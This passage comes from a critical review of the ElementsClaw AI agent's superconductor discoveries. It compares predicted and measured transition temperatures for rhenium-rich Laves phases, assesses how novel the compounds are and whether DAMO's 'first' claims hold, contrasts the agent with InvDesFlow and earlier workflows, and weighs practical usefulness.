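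Li and colleagues give another explanation for the differences, which is that a zero-resistance path usually forms slightly above the temperature where bulk shielding begins. That fits HfZrRe4, which had zero resistance at 6.1 kelvin and a magnetic onset at 5.9, but not Zr3ScRe8 or Hf21Re25, where zero resistance came half a kelvin below the magnetic onset. The resistance test also used a solid slice while the magnetic test used packed powder, so small differences in either direction are unsurprising. In ZrRe2, Yu and colleagues found transition temperatures of 6.44 kelvin from the drop in resistance, 6.16 from the magnetic signal and 6.27 from heat capacity.

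The headline value of 6.5 kelvin is the magnetic onset, which is a reasonable choice and more cautious than 6.8 kelvin. The 6.0 kelvin value matters more to an engineer who wants to pass a current through the material without loss.

### Predicted and measured temperatures

Li and colleagues give both a prediction and a measurement for three of the compounds:

| Compound | Predicted Tc (K) | Measured Tc, magnetic (K) |
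|---|---|---|
| Zr2VRe3 | 11.07 | None in bulk down to 2 |
| Zr3ScRe8 | Above 9 | 6.5 |
| Hf21Re25 | 6.91 | 2.5 |

All three predictions are too high, by at least 2.5 kelvin for Zr3ScRe8, by 4.4 for Hf21Re25 and by at least 9 for Zr2VRe3. The compound with the highest stated prediction was the one that failed. Selecting for high predictions favours overestimates, as with the known superconductors from the literature.

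The agent required a predicted Tc above 4 kelvin. The three hafnium–zirconium compounds all superconduct at nearly 6 kelvin, but Zr4VRe7 and Hf21Re25 superconduct below 4 kelvin and would have missed the threshold if Elements-T had predicted their temperatures correctly.

### What six successes in seven attempts can show

Six out of seven is a high rate for a search of this kind. The stability predictions were even more accurate, since all seven candidates formed the intended compound and the control did not. This may be the most useful result for a laboratory, because trying to make a compound that can't be made wastes time, whatever its predicted Tc.

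Six successes in seven attempts give an imprecise estimate of the success rate. If the seven were independent random picks, the 95% confidence interval would run from 42% to nearly 100%. But they were not independent, because three are the same solid solution in different proportions. Counting those three as one gives four successes in five attempts and an interval from 28% to nearly 100%. If success requires a measured Tc above the agent's own 4-kelvin threshold, the count is four in seven and the interval runs from 18% to 90%.

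None of these intervals applies to the list of 68,000, because only Zr3ScRe8 came from it, and the team did not pick that compound at random. Many of the other candidates contain no rhenium and have no well-studied relatives, so a tool could be wrong about most of them even if it were right about most rhenium compounds.

The experiments also don't show how well the tools distinguish superconductors from other metals, even within this family, because the laboratory tested no stable compound that the tools had predicted would not superconduct. HfZrRe was a control only for stability. If most rhenium-rich compounds of zirconium and hafnium superconduct, as the four already on record suggest, then a program that predicted superconductivity for every compound would also have scored six out of seven.

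The laboratory could run a better test using the agent's existing list of 53 candidates. Nb5N6, Nb2Al, Y2CoRu3 and LaGeIr passed the same filters, contain no rhenium and differ chemically from one another. The physicists could make these four and four stable metals that Elements-C rejected, then measure all eight without knowing which group each came from. If three of the first group and none of the second superconducted, that would be stronger evidence that the tools work than another success with rhenium.

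## How new the compounds and the method are

Five of the six new superconductors are close relatives of ZrRe2, which has long been known to superconduct (Kuderowicz and Wiendlocha, 2026, *Multiband superconductivity in the kagome-lattice superconductor Re2Zr*). For three of the five, a chemist could have predicted Tc to within a few tenths of a kelvin by averaging two known values. The scandium compound, Zr3ScRe8, would have been harder to guess.

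### Laves phases and solid solutions

ZrRe2 and HfRe2 are Laves phases, a large family of metallic compounds with the general formula AB2. The larger A atoms sit in gaps in a network of B atoms. Yu and colleagues count more than 300 Laves phases made of two elements, and more than 900 in which a third element has dissolved. Several dozen Laves phases superconduct, some of them above 10 kelvin, according to *Room-Temperature Superconductivity*. One of these is ScTc2, a compound of scandium and technetium. Its Tc of 10.9 kelvin was the record for the family when Stewart, Cort and Szklarz measured its heat capacity (*Density of states and superconductivity in ScTc2 and ScRe2*, 1982).

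The three hafnium–zirconium compounds have the same 1:2 ratio as HfRe2 and ZrRe2, and so does Zr3ScRe8 if scandium is counted with zirconium. Zr4VRe7 also fits this ratio, but with vanadium replacing some of the rhenium.

In the version of their paper posted on 29 April 2026, Li and colleagues call three of the six candidates "substitutional solid solutions", meaning that hafnium and zirconium share the same sites. The proportions can vary continuously from HfRe2 to ZrRe2, so a laboratory could make any number of others, such as one with 26% hafnium and 74% zirconium on the shared sites. It is therefore reasonable to count the three samples as one discovery.

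The later version drops the term from its introduction and calls HfZrRe4 "de novo generated" in its abstract. Both descriptions can be correct, because Elements-G built the structure from a formula without a template, but the result is what a chemist would get by replacing half the zirconium in ZrRe2 with hafnium.

The symmetry label P6/mmm used by Li and colleagues seems more likely to be a mistake than a sign that the compounds' framework differs from that of ZrRe2. Yu and colleagues and two other research groups report P6₃/mmc for the parent compounds, and a solid solution keeps its parents' framework. A different framework would have made the compounds more novel.

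### How far a chemist could have guessed the results

In *Time-reversal symmetry breaking in frustrated superconductor Re2Hf*, Mandal, Kataria and colleagues (2022) report a Tc of 5.7 kelvin for HfRe2 from magnetic measurements. Yu and colleagues give a corresponding value of 6.16 kelvin for ZrRe2, and Stewart and colleagues give 0.93 kelvin for ScRe2.

The simplest possible guess for a mixture is the average of its parents, weighted by their shares:

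| Compound | Parents | Weighted average (K) | Measured Tc, magnetic (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HfZr3Re8 | ¼ HfRe2, ¾ ZrRe2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| HfZrRe4 | ½ HfRe2, ½ ZrRe2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | ¾ HfRe2, ¼ ZrRe2 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Zr3ScRe8 | ¼ ScRe2, ¾ ZrRe2 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

For the three hafnium–zirconium compounds, the average is within about 0.1 kelvin of the measured Tc. Such close agreement is partly luck, since Tc can differ by more than that between samples of the same compound. *Time-Reversal Symmetry Breaking in Re-Based Kagome Lattice Superconductor* (Mandal, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) reports a Tc of 6.65 kelvin for a different sample of ZrRe2. Using that value raises the averages by up to 0.4 kelvin, which still leaves them close to the measurements.

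Averaging doesn't work for every alloy, because mixing two metals can push Tc well above or below that of both parent compounds. But hafnium and zirconium replace each other easily and have the same number of outer electrons, and calculations put the shorter edge of the unit cell at 5.29 Å in both HfRe2 and ZrRe2. A chemist would have expected Tc to change little. The agent had the same information, since it had already listed both parents as superconductors.

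Hf21Re25 isn't a Laves phase, and there is no comparable way to estimate its Tc. Still, Mandal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most compounds of rhenium with one other element superconduct. Someone who knew this would have guessed, without a neural network, that Hf21Re25 superconducts, though probably not that its Tc is as low as 2.5 kelvin.

Scandium is the exception. ScRe2 has such a low Tc that adding scandium to ZrRe2 looks like a bad idea, and the average would be 4.9 kelvin, or 5.2 with the higher value for ZrRe2. The measured 6.5 kelvin is well above either. Kuderowicz and Wiendlocha's calculations also suggest that scandium should hurt. They find a peak in the number of available electron states just above the energy to which electrons fill ZrRe2, so adding a few electrons should help superconductivity. Scandium has one outer electron fewer than zirconium and moves the compound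 the other way. (Yu and colleagues found no such peak in their own calculation, so this argument is less secure than the measured Tc of ScRe2.)

Elements-T did favour scandium, but its prediction for Zr3ScRe8 was more than 9 kelvin, at least 2.5 kelvin above the measured 6.5, while the average is only 1.6 kelvin too low. Scandium also did not clearly improve on the parent compound, because 6.5 kelvin lies between the two values measured for pure ZrRe2.

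Two other compounds from the same family would make a better test. Elements-T also predicts transition temperatures above 9 kelvin for ZrScRe4 and ZrSc3Re8, whereas the averages are 3.5 and 2.2 kelvin. If ZrSc3Re8 had a transition temperature of 6 kelvin, the network's prediction would reflect something that simple chemical reasoning misses, while a result of 2 kelvin would mean that scandium is harmless only in small amounts.

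### Why the prediction for Zr3ScRe8 was too high

Kuderowicz and Wiendlocha's study also suggests where the overestimate comes from. They calculated the vibrations of ZrRe2 on a 7 × 7 × 3 grid, much finer than the coarsest grids used to calculate Elements-T's training temperatures, and found an electron–phonon coupling (λ) of 0.87 and an average frequency equivalent to 163 kelvin. The McMillan–Allen–Dynes formula then gives 8.9 kelvin if μ*, the term for repulsion between electrons, is 0.10. With a μ* of 0.09, the value used for the training temperatures, it gives about 9.5 kelvin.

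The measured value for the parent compound is 6.65 kelvin or less, so a careful calculation with the usual settings overestimates it by more than 2 kelvin. Elements-T overestimates the value for a close relative of that compound by a similar amount, so the network may be faithfully reproducing the method it was trained on.

To get closer, Kuderowicz and Wiendlocha used a more elaborate method that computes the repulsion instead of assuming a value for it. It gave 7.7 kelvin. The result fell to 6.4 kelvin when they included spin fluctuations, which the calculations behind Elements-T leave out.

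### The case for novelty

Chemists could have predicted much of this, but apparently nobody had made these compositions and reported that they superconduct. There are hundreds of known Laves phases, and many elements could dissolve in each, so somebody has to choose which mixtures to try. ElementsClaw narrowed the choice from 72,000 structures to a few rhenium compounds, which led to the hafnium–zirconium series. The choice of Zr3ScRe8 from the list of 68,000 also went against what one would expect from ScRe2, although people applied the final criteria.

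Correcting the GNoME entry for Zr4VRe7 to show its hexagonal structure would be useful to anyone who computes properties from that database, including people who don't study superconductors.

The hafnium–zirconium series may also help show whether its parent compounds, HfRe2 and ZrRe2, are unconventional superconductors. In 2022, Mandal and colleagues fired muons, short-lived particles that respond to magnetic fields, into HfRe2. Below Tc, they detected a weak magnetic field of about 0.1 millitesla that they had not applied. Ordinary electron pairs don't create such a field, so the result suggests an unconventional form of superconductivity. The 2024 study found possible signs of the same effect in ZrRe2.

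Kuderowicz and Wiendlocha show that ordinary pairing through vibrations can explain the Tc of ZrRe2, but do not settle the origin of the field. Physicists could repeat the muon experiment on HfZrRe4 and neighbouring compounds to see whether the field changes smoothly with composition, though Li and colleagues did not choose the compounds for this purpose.

### The claims to be first

Chang reports DAMO's claim that ElementsClaw is the industry's first AI agent for discovering superconductors, while 赵 states this as fact. 赵 also reports that Yu Rong, who leads DAMO's work on AI for science, said the compounds are the first superconductors discovered by an AI agent and verified by experiments. Neither report compares the system with earlier searches.

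Both claims depend on what "agent" means, and they are wrong if it means any system that uses machine learning to choose materials. In 2023, Pogue and colleagues published *Closed-loop superconducting materials discovery*, in which a model predicted superconductors, a laboratory tested some of them, and the team retrained the model on the results, including the failures. Over four rounds, the team found a new superconductor made of zirconium, indium and nickel, and rediscovered five that were missing from the training data. The success rate more than doubled. Li and colleagues describe no comparable loop for ElementsClaw.

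Gibson and colleagues worked at a scale closer to ElementsClaw's in *Developing a complete AI-accelerated workflow for superconductor discovery* (2025). Their neural network predicts the Eliashberg function, the curve from which physicists calculate λ. The workflow narrowed more than 1.3 million candidate structures to 741 stable compounds, each with a Tc above 5 kelvin in a full calculation. The team then made two previously unreported compounds and confirmed that both superconduct.

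The claims are more plausible if "agent" means a language model that calls other software, because neither of these earlier projects relied on a language model to read papers and direct the tools. But only DAMO's own statements support this narrower claim, which also depends on how much of the discovery one credits to the agent. The case for crediting the agent is stronger for HfZrRe4, whose structure the tools generated and whose stability they checked, than for Zr3ScRe8, which was selected using criteria that people supplied.

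The paper's abstract is more modest than the publicity and makes no claim to be first. Li and colleagues distinguish ElementsClaw from programs that only predict or generate crystals, and from general "AI Scientist" systems. They also compare it with A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes materials. In April they criticised A-Lab for lacking an agent's ability to call external tools and work with human experts, but in the later version they call the two approaches complementary. They don't compare ElementsClaw with another search for superconductors in these passages or in the supplement's closing discussion.

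### InvDesFlow, a similar set of tools without an agent

Comparing ElementsClaw with other work from Renmin University helps to separate what the agent adds from what its tools do. *InvDesFlow* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search developed largely at the university. Hao Sun, of its school of artificial intelligence, is listed as an author of both papers.

InvDesFlow has a counterpart to each of the four tools in ElementsClaw: a diffusion model that generates crystals, a classifier for superconductivity, a network that predicts formation energy, and another that predicts Tc. These are separate networks, whereas ElementsClaw makes all four from Elements. InvDesFlow's generator chooses the elements as well as their positions, while Elements-G needs a formula to start from.

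Han and colleagues trained the generator on only 105 materials, those for which Choudhary and Garrity had calculated a Tc of at least 5 kelvin. They used the same 105 as the positive examples for the classifier. The classifier correctly identified 99% of them, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy on new materials if it was tested on the same materials it was trained on.

The search produced 74 candidates with a predicted Tc of at least 15 kelvin. Han and colleagues ran full calculations on three compounds of boron, carbon and nitrogen and found two to be stable superconductors. B5CN2 has a calculated Tc of 15.9 kelvin at ordinary pressure. B4CN3 reaches 24.1 kelvin, but only at 5 gigapascals. Calculations of its vibrations show that at ordinary pressure its structure would collapse into another form. ElementsClaw's stored procedures don't include a vibration test for stability.

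Both temperatures are far higher than anything ElementsClaw has produced, but they were calculated with a μ* of 0.10, while ElementsClaw's 6.5 kelvin was measured in a sample. The same μ* gives 8.9 kelvin for ZrRe2, which is over 2 kelvin too high. InvDesFlow's workflow ends with the calculation, so it doesn't show whether the two compounds can be made.

Han and colleagues looked for a high Tc and accepted unfamiliar chemistry, while Li and colleagues set a threshold of 4 kelvin and chose metals that a laboratory could melt together in an afternoon. Li and colleagues' approach is more likely to yield a confirmed superconductor but less likely to yield a useful one. This difference in likely results comes from the thresholds and the choice of materials, so it doesn't show whether an agent is better than a fixed workflow.

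### The temperatures in practical terms

Zr4VRe7 and Hf21Re25 would not superconduct in liquid helium at 4.2 kelvin, the usual coolant for superconducting magnets. Li and colleagues themselves write that Hf21Re25 is "not a high-performance discovery". The other new compounds would work in liquid helium, but engineers already have several materials with more room to spare:

| Material | Tc (K) | Typical use |
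|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | 6.5 | None |
| Niobium–titanium | about 9.5 | Hospital scanners, particle accelerators |
| Niobium–tin (Nb3Sn) | about 18 | Stronger magnets for research and fusion |
| Magnesium diboride | 39 | Some cables and magnets |
| YBa2Cu3O7 (a cuprate) | about 92 | Tapes for power cables and very strong magnets |

YBa2Cu3O7 superconducts in liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is far cheaper than helium. Han and colleagues cite the cost of helium cooling as a main reason to look for superconductors with a higher Tc.

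How far Tc exceeds the coolant's temperature matters because the magnetic field a superconductor can withstand, called its critical field, falls to zero as the material warms to Tc. At 4.2 kelvin, the critical field is about 41% of its maximum for a material with a Tc of 6.5 kelvin and about 67% for one with a Tc of 9.5 kelvin, according to a standard formula that Mandal and colleagues applied to ZrRe2 in 2024.

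That maximum is unknown for the new compounds, since Li and colleagues report no critical fields. The figures for ZrRe2 differ by a factor of five. Yu and colleagues give 12.8 tesla, extrapolated from resistance measurements in fields of up to 5 tesla, while Mandal and colleagues give 2.4 tesla from magnetic data. A maximum of 12.8 tesla would be respectable for a magnet material, but 2.4 tesla would rule out most uses.

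Laves phases are less hard and brittle than some other superconductors with a similar Tc, according to *Room-Temperature Superconductivity*, which makes them easier to shape into wire. But Zr3ScRe8 is 82% rhenium by weight, and rhenium is one of the rarest elements in the Earth's crust. Niobium–titanium is cheaper, is easy to draw into wire, and superconducts at a higher temperature.

A search for more useful superconductors would need a threshold well above 4 kelvin, such as the 15 kelvin used in InvDesFlow, but Elements-T is less reliable in that range.
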